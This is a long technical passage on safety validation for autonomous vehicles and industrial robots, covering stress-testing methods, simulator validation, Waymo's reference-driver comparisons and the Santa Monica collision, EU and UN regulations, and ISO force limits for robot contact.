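Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher score. The program controls the surroundings of the system under test, such as a robotaxi. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a prototype system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

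1. The engineer sets a starting scene and defines failure, for example contact with a pedestrian.
2. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as the pedestrian speeding up or noise in a sensor reading.
3. The simulator advances one step and returns the probability of that disturbance and whether the car has failed.
4. The program loses points for each disturbance according to how improbable it is, and loses many more if the run ends without a failure.
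5. Over many runs, the program learns which disturbances lead to failure at the lowest cost.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the problem as finding the most probable sequence of states and disturbances that ends in a failure. The probabilities of successive disturbances multiply, so the score adds their logarithms instead.

Suppose the car hits a pedestrian after three fairly unusual events with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. This sequence has a probability of one in 1,000. Another crash needs two ordinary events, each with a probability of 0.5, and a very rare one with a probability of 0.0001. Its probability is one in 40,000, so the program should return the first crash.

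The method does not require access to the internal workings of the software being tested, so an outside assessor could use it on a developer's simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted the method for cars using deep reinforcement learning. This approach was more efficient than an older tree-search method and found failures that were more likely to occur. Lee also describes an extension that looks for failures occurring in one system but not another, which would help compare a software update with the previous version.

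The most likely failure isn't always the most useful one to find. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that the search tends to find crashes that no car could have avoided, such as a pedestrian jumping under the wheels, and to find the same type repeatedly. They built knowledge of driving into the search and found a wider range of failures. The search still produces a list of failures, not a crash rate, and many less likely paths to failure may together be more probable than the most likely one.

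### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) estimates a crash rate by using reinforcement learning to choose the sampling distribution q. Simulated cars around the test vehicle drive normally almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network raises the chance that one of them does something dangerous, such as cutting in. The more likely the network made that manoeuvre compared with ordinary traffic, the proportionally less weight the simulator gives the result.

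The same rarity makes such a network hard to train. In a long drive among dozens of cars, nearly every moment has nothing to do with a crash, and the random variation from these moments obscures the few that matter. The researchers therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training record, joined up the critical ones and trained the network on those alone, which is why they called the learning "dense".

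They then drove a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks while a computer simulated the traffic around it. They reported that the method evaluated the vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. At that rate, a test that would have taken 100 million runs would take between 1,000 and 100,000. That was a large advance in 2023, but the speed-up is not evidence that the virtual drivers cut in as often as real ones do.

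Recent papers increasingly use dangerous scenarios to improve driving software as well as to test it. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) cites a 2026 follow-up by Feng and colleagues on using dense learning to overcome a plateau in vehicle safety. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses adversarial training, which trains the software on situations chosen to make it fail. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes risk fields, which assign a danger value to each position around the car. These values give the software feedback throughout a drive, even if the car never crashes.

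Developers have to keep training and test scenarios separate, as they do with training pictures. After training the car on failures from one search, they need to run a new search to find out whether it has become safer or has only learned those cases.

### Generated worlds

Until recently, simulated streets were either built by programmers and artists or reconstructed from recorded drives. A generative world model instead learns from large amounts of video to predict what a car's sensors will record next, given what they have just recorded and what the car does. Waymo announced one on 6 February 2026, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. According to Waymo (2026), it produces both camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses.

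Engineers can change how the car drives in the Waymo World Model, for example to see what would have happened had it gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or type a description of the weather, the time of day or an entire scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. A reconstruction of a recorded drive tends to break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the original car never recorded those views. Waymo says its model stays realistic in such cases because it can generate what is missing.

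Simulation lets developers test rare events without waiting for them to happen on the road. A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by TTNews said the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never directly observed. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

However, generating a scene with an elephant does not show how often elephants appear, so an engineer who wants a crash rate still has to get p(x) from another source. And because the fleet has never recorded the event, there may be no real lidar data to compare with the generated data. Waymo's announcement includes impressive demonstrations but no figures for the model's accuracy or for how many failures it has helped to find. The announcement supports the claim that engineers can now test the car in many more situations, but it does not yet show how much safer the car has become.

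### Simulated robots and workers

The scenario for a simulated workcell includes the arm, its load, the safety controls and the people nearby. For the casting cell described earlier, engineers could vary the speed of the loader's reach, the light curtain's response time and the casting's weight. They would measure the smallest gap between arm and worker, or the force of any contact.

People are the hardest part of a simulation to model. A simulation in which the worker always follows the instructions will miss the hazards that arise when someone leans in for a dropped part. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by Creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, treated finding such hazards as a search problem. Their program considers only actions that are possible at that point in the work, tries small departures from the instructions before large ones,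 and uses a measure of risk to steer the search towards dangerous behaviour. They demonstrated it on a workflow with one worker, a robot arm and a mobile robot. The program produces a list of hazards for the assessor to examine. Estimating an injury rate from that list would require knowing how often workers behave in these ways, which few factories record.

Learned manipulation policies, the networks that turn camera images into arm movements, can fail just because of a new lamp or an unfamiliar object on the table. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to change such details in pictures from the robot's cameras and predicted how much worse the policy would perform. They compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on real robots in 12 altered conditions. On average, the predicted success rate was within 19 percentage points of the real one,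 so if the method predicts 60%, the true rate could easily be 45% or 75%. This is accurate enough for choosing which conditions to test first, but not for certification.

World models are now used for robots too. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team (2025) used a video model to generate what a two-armed robot's cameras would see as it worked. The team compared the simulations with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the robot's software, and showed that the simulations could predict which versions would do better. The team also used the simulations to look for unsafe behaviour. Most of this work, however, measures whether a robot completes its task, which it can do even if its elbow hits someone along the way.

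### Comparing a car with a modelled human

A simulated crash does not necessarily show that the software is at fault, because some crashes are unavoidable. Waymo therefore compares its software with a reference driver, as described earlier. Its reference model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), uses response times and evasive manoeuvres based on research on human drivers, but represents a driver who is more consistently attentive than any real one.

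*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses the driver model. Engineers collect conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light, from records of human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own testing and expert knowledge. They group these conflicts by type and by who is involved, such as a cyclist or another car. To pass, the Waymo software must perform about as well as the model or better in each group. It does not have to beat the model in every scenario, partly because the model has an unfair advantage. The engineers simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best result, whereas a real driver has to choose one.

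The 2022 version of the method used track tests to validate the simulated results. According to the abstract of the 2026 version, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026), all the tests are now simulations, though some use sensor data recorded on a track or on the road. Waymo (2022) reported that its system performed comparably to or better than NIEON, both for collisions in general and for those that could cause serious injury. The company treats the specific scenarios and metrics as proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

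Waymo has published more detailed figures for a small set of reconstructed crashes. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues took fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the Waymo software in place of the driver who had to respond. They obtained 16 conflicts.

| | Waymo software | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
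| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

This is encouraging, since the model is already better than real drivers. But the software prevented only two more collisions than the model, too few to show reliably that it would do better in other conflicts. Waymo (2022) wrote that the study was meant to examine a new way of using such a model, not to set exact specifications for it.

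Kusano and colleagues did not weight their scenarios by how often they occur, so a pass does not yield a crash rate. They also tested only reactions to conflicts that someone else starts, so their tests are not designed to find failures such as driving into a closed construction site. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

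Another limitation is that NIEON copies the behaviour of the software under test until the conflict begins, as Scanlon and colleagues explain. In the parked-van example, it would pass the van at the same speed as the robotaxi, so the comparison could show which of them reacts better, but not whether the robotaxi was already going too fast.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced a successor called ReD, for "reference driver", developed with researchers at TU Delft. NIEON mainly models when a driver reacts, while ReD also models how the driver's beliefs about the situation change and how the driver chooses between braking and swerving. Unlike NIEON, ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a danger and avoids the conflict altogether. The research behind it, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), tested the model in three very different scenarios, a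 small sample of what happens on roads. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine how the modelled driver behaves.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The robotaxi was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

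Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed, but other researchers have reviewed only the method and not this calculation. The Robot Report noted that the claim was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

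The claim is plausible. If both the car and the human braked at 7 metres per second squared, a typical value for hard braking, the human would only have to brake about 0.3 seconds later than the car to hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The approach speed matters at least as much as the reaction. Braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount, here at least 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is only 225, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached her. This rough calculation ignores, for instance, how far she would have moved in the meantime. If Waymo used NIEON in its published form, the modelled human also approached at 17 mph, so we can't tell from the 14 mph figure whether a careful driver would have been going slower past a school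 at drop-off time.

As of 7 September 2026, the NTSB's page still described the cause of the crash as under investigation. Its preliminary account gives no speed at impact and no comparison with a human driver. The NTSB placed the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) inferred that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible but not certain, because the car had just turned at a junction and could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph within those 40 feet.

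The federal vehicle safety regulator is investigating the car's approach. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says the investigation will examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the presence of children, and will cover speed limits. The regulator also asked Waymo for any simulations related to the incident, but the spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. ReD could in principle estimate what speed a careful driver would have chosen on that street, but Waymo's announcement of the model does not mention the collision.

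## Checking whether a simulator can be trusted

A developer might simulate a car passing a parked van a million times. Before those results can support a safety case, the developer has to find out how far they differ from what the car would do on a real street.

### Where simulation and reality differ

The differences fall into five groups, shown here for the robotaxi and the casting cell.

| Source of error | Car | Robot arm |
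|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | Simulated rain lacks the headlight reflections that hide a pedestrian from a real camera | The simulated casting is dull, while glare from a real one hides its edge |
| Physics and contact | Simulated tyres grip a wet road too well | An oily casting slips out of the real gripper but not the simulated one |
| Other people's behaviour | Simulated children cross at a steady pace, while a real one turns and runs back | The simulated worker pulls away when the arm moves, while a real one is talking to a colleague |
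| Timing | The simulator delivers each image instantly, while a hot computer in the real car takes 0.2 seconds longer | A busy network delays the real stop command by 50 milliseconds, in which the arm moves another 5 centimetres |
| Scenarios nobody thought of | A mattress slides off a roof rack | Someone hangs a coat over a sensor |

Whether a difference between a simulator and reality matters depends on what the simulator is used for. A simulator with crude images may be good enough for working out braking distances but useless for finding out whether the camera detects a child at dusk. Engineers therefore validate a simulator separately for each use.

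Some of the mismatch between simulated and real results is due to chance. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, note that a real arm may succeed once and fail the next time from the same starting position. To reduce this effect, they gave the real and simulated controllers the same random seed and, for each real starting position, averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions.

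### Running matched tests

The basic way to measure the gap is to run the same test in both worlds.

1. Decide what the simulator is for and how large an error that use can tolerate.
2. Run the test on a track and record whatever could affect the result, such as the speed, the load and the state of the road.
3. Recreate the test in the simulator with the same version of the driving software.
4. Compare the inputs (what the camera recorded), the intermediate outputs (when the software detected the dummy and how hard it told the car to brake) and the outcome (where the car stopped).
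5. Calculate an error bound, and use the simulator only in the conditions tested.

Comparing outcomes alone is risky because two errors can cancel out. If the simulated camera shows the dummy 0.2 seconds too late, a simulated car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour stops 2.8 metres too far along the road. Simulated tyres that grip too well could shorten the stop by the same amount. The car would then stop in the right place although both models were wrong, and on a different surface its stopping point would no longer match the real car's.

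Suppose the robotaxi developer wants to simulate emergency stops from 50 kilometres per hour and can tolerate an error of 1 metre (all figures here are invented). Engineers make ten stops on a dry track and ten on a wet one, then simulate each stop.

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Average braking distance, simulated | 12.1 m | 13.8 m |
| Average braking distance, real | 12.2 m | 18.0 m |
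| Average difference, d | 0.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Standard deviation of the differences, s | 0.3 m | 1.0 m |
| Likely range for the next difference | −0.6 to 0.8 m | 1.8 to 6.6 m |

The last row comes from this formula:

range = d ± 2.37s

The factor of 2.37 applies to ten pairs. If the differences follow a bell curve, the range should contain the next difference 95% of the time.

On dry roads, the simulator meets the 1-metre limit, and the developer can add 0.8 metres to each simulated distance as a margin. On wet roads, its error is far outside the limit. If a person is 15 metres away when braking starts, the simulated car stops 1.2 metres short of them, but a real car with average wet braking hits them at about 20 kilometres per hour.

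The intermediate outputs help to find the cause of the mismatch. If the software detected the dummy at the same moment in simulation and in the real test, and commanded the same braking, the camera model did not cause it. The simulated car slowed at 7 metres per second squared and the real one at 5.4, which suggests an error in how the simulator models the tyres or the road surface.

An overall average could have hidden the problem. With 90 dry stops and 10 wet ones, the average difference would be 0.5 metres, well within the limit. The developer therefore has to specify which conditions the simulator must pass separately, and should do so before seeing the results.

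The developer could now adjust the simulated grip until the ten wet stops match, but would need new wet stops to check the adjustment. Until then, the simulator is valid for dry stops from about 50 kilometres per hour, with similar tyres and load, on a similar surface. There is no evidence that it is accurate for stops from 70 kilometres per hour or on a steep hill.

Matched tests cover only scenarios that someone thought to test. To find others, the developer can compare the simulator's scenario library with the events the fleet encounters on the road, and count those that have no counterpart in the library.

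### What the EU and UN rules require

The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document much of this procedure for the virtual toolchain, meaning all the linked programs and models behind a simulated result. The manufacturer must produce a "simulation handbook" that explains the toolchain's purpose, the assumptions that limit it, and why its remaining differences from reality are acceptable for the test's purpose.

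The manufacturer also has to vary the inputs to find which ones affect the result most. In the braking example, these would include tyre grip. It must estimate how uncertain those inputs are, calculate how uncertain they make the result, and add a safety margin where needed. It has to keep every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification, and be able to repeat a randomised run exactly. How closely the assessor examines a tool depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system.

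The rules let the manufacturer validate individual models, combinations of them or the complete system, depending on the toolchain. Testing only the parts would be a mistake, because a delay between two programs may show up only when they run together.

The rules set no figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer proposes one, which is reasonable because braking distances and detection rates need different limits, but a reviewer should ask when it chose the figure. The rules also require enough validation scenarios for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner" outside the validated scope, but no test can show this. For example, ten stops on a dry road cannot establish that the toolchain simulates braking equally well on a wet one. A more realistic provision requires the assessment to define the limits within which the manufacturer may use the toolchain.

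An authority cannot approve a vehicle on simulations alone. It must also conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, except those that don't apply to the vehicle's ODD. In the track tests, for example, a pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 kilometres per hour, a cyclist dummy crosses at 15, and a vehicle in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared or harder. The authority chooses the combinations of speeds, positions and other details. If it also asks the manufacturer to predict each result in simulation beforehand, it gets pairs of simulated and real results from tests the manufacturer did not select.

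*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the toolchain requirements. It added physical checks for automated valet parking, such as whether the car stops when the smallest road user it is designed to detect is just beyond a ramp.

The UN rules also require credible simulations. On 10 June 2026, twelve days before the session that voted on the rules, a proposed amendment to the global technical regulation added a paragraph on toolchains. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. In the braking example, the manufacturer would have to state that the toolchain is unsuitable for wet roads.

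An assessor then runs confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. A European Commission proposal for the guidance would base the choice of scenarios on the vehicle's ODD and safety case, and would let the assessor test at the edge of the ODD or beyond it. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed wording that would have these tests verify the accuracy of the manufacturer's own testing, except for road tests that can't be replicated precisely. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both proposals.

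Confirmatory tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Repeating the wet stop in the same simulator would only reproduce the wrong distance, so the assessor needs a track test to expose the error. The June proposal's detailed provisions on track tests apply when an assessor conducts or requires such tests. This suggests track tests are not compulsory in every case, which would make the UN rules weaker than the EU's on this point.

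### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still reduce the number of real tests needed to estimate an average. In the method of control variates, engineers run n tests in both worlds and another k in simulation only. They then estimate the real average, μ:

μ ≈ (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

F is the result of a real test, G is the simulated result of the same test, and G′ is a result from the extra simulations. The number β sets how much weight the simulator gets.

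Suppose a robotaxi passes 100 pedestrians and leaves an average gap of 1.50 metres. In simulation, the same passes average 1.80 metres, and 10,000 further passes average 1.70 metres. With β = 1, the estimate is 1.50 − 1.80 + 1.70 = 1.40 metres. This corrects both for the simulator, which overstates the gap by 0.30 metres, and for the 100 real passes, which happened to be slightly easier than usual.

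Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that with the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is:

variance = (Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With 10,000 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs are as informative as about 500 real tests. At a correlation of 0.5 they are as informative as 133, and at 0.1 only 101. A constant bias in the simulator is not a problem, but tests that go badly in reality must also tend to go badly in simulation.

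The basic form of prediction-powered inference fixes β at 1. It takes the simulated average and adds the average difference between the real and simulated results in the pairs. As Badithela and colleagues explain, this helps only if those differences vary less than the real results do. If real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation has to exceed 0.5. Below that, adding the simulations makes the estimate less precise than using the real tests alone.

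In theory, control variates avoid that loss because the best β shrinks to zero when the simulator is useless. But engineers have to estimate β and the variance from the pairs, and with few pairs the error range can be too narrow. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, the range could become less reliable as they added simulations. Their method, SureSim, gives ranges that remain valid for small samples. *Beyond Binary Success*, a 2026 framework for testing fine manipulation, also uses prediction-powered inference. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) applies the control-variate correction during training.

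Both methods assume that the real and simulated tests come from the same mix of situations. If engineers drive mostly in difficult places, they need to correct for that too. The methods also estimate averages, not rare events. If neither the 100 real passes nor their simulated counterparts include a crash, the correction is zero and the estimated crash rate is the simulator's. When crashes happen once in a million passes, 100 crash-free passes provide almost no evidence about whether that rate is right.

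### How well simulated results have matched real ones

The two studies measured very different levels of agreement.

| Study | Machine and task | Paired tests | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Car at intersections | 138 | Above 0.9 | Variance 82–83% lower |
| Luo and colleagues | Car on bends | 75 | Above 0.9 | Variance 70–74% lower |
| Luo and colleagues | Four-legged robot following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Variance less than 1% lower |
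| Badithela and colleagues | Arm with a controller trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | Arm with a general-purpose controller, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same arm and controller, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

Luo and colleagues measured the car's distance from the nearest vehicle and from the centre of its lane. At intersections, the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle was 10.6 metres from real drives alone, with a standard error of about 1.0. Adding 781 simulations changed the estimate to 9.6 metres and cut the standard error to about 0.4. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives instead of 138.

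The test conditions favoured the simulator because it rebuilt drives that the same driving software had already made. The simulated car was therefore likely to stay close to the recorded route, where reconstructions work best. The test's two measures also did not include collisions.

A correlation can depend heavily on the choice of tests. Badithela and colleagues had the robot arm move toy kitchen items into a box. When they left out the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05, although the arm, its software and the simulator were the same. The simulator reproduced the large difference between the hardest position and the three easier ones, but not the small differences among the easier ones. A developer could therefore raise the correlation by adding a few obviously difficult tests, without making the simulator more accurate. A reviewer should ask for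 results for each group of tests as well as the overall figure.

Checking whether simulated and real tests agree on controllers' overall scores is different from checking whether they agree on individual trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that WorldEval, a method for testing robots in generated video, reports correlations across four controllers. With four points, unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more about one time in ten. The Gemini Robotics study described earlier provides stronger evidence because it compared eight controllers on five tasks. But a simulator that ranks every controller correctly can still overstate all their success rates, which matters if even the best one is unsafe. Methods that use generated video also need a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded, and that judgment can be wrong.

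### When the software trained in the same simulator

Training in a simulator rewards any behaviour that scores well there, including behaviour that relies on the simulator's errors. If simulated tyres grip too well in the rain, a car trained on them may learn to brake late. A test in the same simulator contains the same error, so the car passes but then stops too late on a real wet road. Software trained elsewhere might also pass wrongly, but it could not have learned to rely on that particular error.

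The four-legged robot in Luo and colleagues' study learned to walk in simulation, and its simulated tracking errors had almost no correlation with its real ones. This fits the concern but doesn't prove it, since the researchers did not compare the robot with one trained another way. They raised the correlation to 0.62 by using 50 of the paired simulated and real tests to fit a correction. By their formula, 145 more pairs would then be as informative as 200 real tests alone, so after counting the 50 used for fitting, the method saves only about five real tests.

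Tuning a simulator can also make a machine seem to perform better than it does. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting to maximize their robot's performance. The simulated success rate alone could therefore have been too high, but the tuning was acceptable because they used real trials to correct the result.

Keeping test scenarios out of training works best if the developer holds out whole streets or types of object, since a scenario is hardly new if it only repeats a training scenario with the same van at a slightly different speed. An assessor can keep some scenarios secret and report only the number of failures, so that developers do not train on the secret ones by accident.

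Testing on new streets in the same simulator won't reveal an error in how it models tyres, because the tyre model stays the same. To find that error, the developer needs a separately built simulator or real tests kept out of both training and tuning. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses one learned simulator for both training and evaluation, and compares the scores with results from real robots. The robotaxi's developer can make a similar comparison by finishing training, recording the stopping distances the simulator predicts for a wet road, and only then testing the car on a wet track.

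## Testing robots in the workplace

A simulation of the casting cell can't show whether the electrician connected the gate switch to the right terminal. To check the connection, an engineer has to open the gate while the real arm is moving. Factories do this during acceptance testing, after the installer finishes the cell and before anyone works in it.

### Acceptance tests on the factory floor

The engineer tests each safety function against its specification, which for the light curtain includes the 300-millisecond limit for stopping the arm. She runs the arm at full speed, fully extended and carrying the heaviest casting, because it takes longest to stop under these conditions. A rod pushed through the beams triggers the stop, and a recorder measures the time until the arm is still. After ten repeats, she compares the slowest stop, not the average, with the limit.

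Other tests for this cell might look like this.

| Test | What the engineer does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Presses each button, then releases it | The arm stops and doesn't restart on release |
| Reset | Tries to reach the reset button from inside the cell | Nobody inside can reach it |
| Broken wire | Disconnects one of the gate switch's two channels, then opens and closes the gate | The arm stops and refuses to restart |
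| Power loss | Cuts the power while the arm holds a casting | The arm doesn't sag and the gripper keeps its hold |
| Teaching | Releases the hand-held enabling switch, then squeezes it hard | The arm stops both times, since a frightened person may do either |
| Jam | Wedges a casting and clears it by following the instructions | The technician can finish without bypassing a safeguard |

The broken-wire test is easy to leave out because the gate still seems to work when one channel has failed. The other channel stops the arm, so the fault becomes dangerous only when that channel fails too. The engineer therefore has to check that the controller detects the first fault.

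Teaching, maintenance and recovery need as much testing as production. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, set-up or adjustment, when people are inside the fence. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 listed ten basic tasks for the risk assessment. The 2025 edition lists 22, including commissioning, software integration and disposal, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

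The engineer has to repeat the affected tests whenever the tool, the workpiece or the layout changes. An arm with a heavier gripper takes longer to stop, and it can trap someone against a new shelf placed beside it. Safety settings can also change without anyone noticing, so the 2025 edition requires a checksum, a number calculated from the settings that changes if anyone alters them. A technician can compare it with the number recorded at acceptance.

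### Why no robot is collaborative by itself

ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in ISO 10218-2, and states that only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the arm, its tool, the workpiece, the program and the surrounding equipment. An arm that can safely hand someone a box of tissues might injure them when handing over a hot metal bolt. Manufacturers have long sold light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots", and some buyers took the name to mean that the arms needed no further safeguards.

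Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, points out that many factories buy equipment and assemble it themselves without realising that Part 2 then applies to them. She led the standard's expert group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She adds that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has no more than 10 kilograms of moving parts, cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second, and cannot push with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres of water. It must meet all three limits through its physical design, so a stronger arm cannot qualify by using software to slow it down. All other robots, the vast majority, are Class II.

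The manufacturer may build a Class I robot's safety functions to PL b, while a Class II robot generally needs PL d. The lower level makes sense for an arm too weak to hurt anyone, but the class does not account for the tool. If the application needs a PL d stop because the arm holds a blade, a PL b stop in the arm is not enough. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the example of a stop signal that passes through a PL b robot and a PL c tool. Without detailed failure rates for both, the integrator can claim only PL b for the combination.

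Part 2 gives default performance levels (PL) for individual functions. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists PL c for the emergency stop and PL d for the protective stop, which a light curtain or gate switch triggers. The emergency stop can have the lower level because it is a backup that depends on someone pressing it. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment.

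The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, but under the Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

One way to let a small robot arm hand parts to a worker with no fence or light curtain between them is power and force limiting, which allows contact but keeps it below injury limits. The arm has to be moving slowly enough before contact because, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), detecting a collision and then stopping is too slow to reduce the first peak in force by much.

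The limits depend on whether the person can move away. An arm that bumps a worker's chest in open space pushes them back, and the force soon falls. If the worker's back is against a wall, the arm keeps squeezing. The standard calls the free impact transient contact and the squeeze quasi-static contact.

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots, sets limits on sustained force that range from 65 newtons for the face to 140 for the chest and 220 for the thigh, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). Researchers at the University of Mainz measured these limits by pressing a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure became painful. The specification permits at least twice as much force in impacts shorter than half a second.

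To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a weight behind a spring. The spring compresses until robot and body part move at the same speed. The energy that goes into compressing it is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed relative to the person and μ is the reduced mass:

μ = (m_R × m_H)/(m_R + m_H)

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot and m_H that of the body part. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

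v = F/√(μk)

For a brief blow to the chest, F is 280 newtons, twice the sustained limit. The specification gives the chest a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. It approximates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts, carrying 2 kilograms of gripper and workpiece, therefore has an approximate effective mass of 10 kilograms. μ is then 8 kilograms, and the speed limit is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 metres per second.

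| Contact with the 10 kg robot | F (N) | μ (kg) | k (N/m) | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move back | 280 | 8 | 25,000 | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, against a wall | 140 | 10 | 25,000 | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand, free to move back | 280 | 0.57 | 75,000 | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, flat on a table | 140 | 10 | 75,000 | 0.16 m/s |

For trapped body parts, the table sets μ equal to the robot's mass, because the body part cannot recoil. The speed limit for a trapped hand is about an eighth of the limit for a free hand. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) recommends setting μ this way and notes that the specification changes only the force limit. For two commercial arms, *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates limits of 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second for a clamped hand. *A General Safety Framework* reads the final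 draft of the 2025 standard as treating any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, which would be too fast for a hand caught between either arm and a tabletop.

The shape of whatever hits the person can matter more than its weight. If the small arm carries 5 kilograms instead of 2, its speed limit for hitting the chest falls only from 0.63 to 0.57 metres per second. But *Safe physical HRI* (2019) also uses a pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre for a brief blow to the chest. If a corner of the workpiece touches the chest over half a square centimetre, the force limit is 120 newtons, and the speed limit drops to 0.27 metres per second.

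According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO kept these force and pressure limits unchanged in an annex to the 2025 standard. ISO had written in 2016 that it expected them to evolve. In newer work, Fraunhofer IFF (2021) tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device to calculate limits for brief and sustained contact. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the standards committees have these results and will consider them in the next revision. Until then, the limits rest mainly on healthy volunteers, so employers should be cautious about applying them to workers with brittle bones, for example.

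### Measuring the contact

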